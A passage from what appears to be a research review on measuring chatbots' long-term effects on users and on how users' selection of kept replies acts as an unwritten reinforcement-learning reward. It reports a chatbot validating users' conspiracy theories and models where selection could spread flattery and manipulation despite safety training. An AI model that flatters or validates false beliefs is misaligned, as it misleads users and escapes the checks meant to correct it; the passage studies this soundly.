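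*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the difference with questionnaires that psychologists have validated, for example on loneliness, dependence and sense of purpose. Researchers have used these questionnaires in chatbot trials lasting three to twelve weeks. The trials are limited because people drop out, volunteers may be unusual, and participants may behave differently when they know that researchers are reading their conversations. Mitchell and colleagues would also like models to estimate well-being from what users write, but warn that these estimates are still weak.

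For a large company, the delay in measuring outcomes is a bigger obstacle than sample size. A test needs about 1,600 completed questionnaires per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two policies. But a three-month outcome arrives after several new versions have been released. A company could still use that outcome as a guardrail and compare a holdout group with everyone else.

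Questionnaires also miss harm that people don't recognise. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had validated. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret, so a reward for low regret would have counted their conversations as successes. An optional mode in which the chatbot challenges users has a similar weakness, because the people who need it most may be the least likely to choose it.

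### Selection as a hidden reward

A company can train on user approval without intending to. People publish or keep the replies they like, and the next model learns from what they kept. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that this is a form of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, one of its basic algorithms, changes a model's parameters in this direction:

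average of r · ∇ log π(reply)

Here r is the reward, π(reply) is the probability of the reply, and ∇ log π(reply) is the change in parameters that would make the reply more likely. If r is 1 for every reply that users keep and 0 for the rest, the discarded replies drop out of the formula, leaving ordinary fine-tuning on the kept replies. The users' choices therefore act as a reward that nobody wrote down or tested.

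Researchers used this kind of selection in experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model. The model attempted 1,000 puzzles of each of three types, a program kept the correct solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the next model on them. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many puzzles of two types and five times as many of the third.

Corrêa and colleagues warn that the hidden reward could work against safety training. Suppose 10% of replies are flattering and users are twice as likely to keep a flattering reply as any other. Repeated selection would then spread flattery in the same way it spread goodbyes, to 47% of replies after three rounds. If safety training cut the odds of flattery by a third each round, the share would still reach 21%.

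The puzzle experiments don't test this, because a program that accepts only correct solutions doesn't reward flattery. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues' simulation, where safety examples did not stop manipulation, though the reward there was explicit. Yang and colleagues found that, for each family of models, the four training datasets that most strongly activated the model's internal representation of sycophancy were all collections of example answers. This suggests that examples can teach flattery without an explicit reward, but the researchers did not check by retraining models without those datasets.

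The argument applies directly to companies that select training examples from their own logs, as Kaon and Meta do. Unlike a company that trains on text from the web, they have both the replies they kept and the ones they rejected, so they can measure how much more flattery the kept replies contain before training on them.
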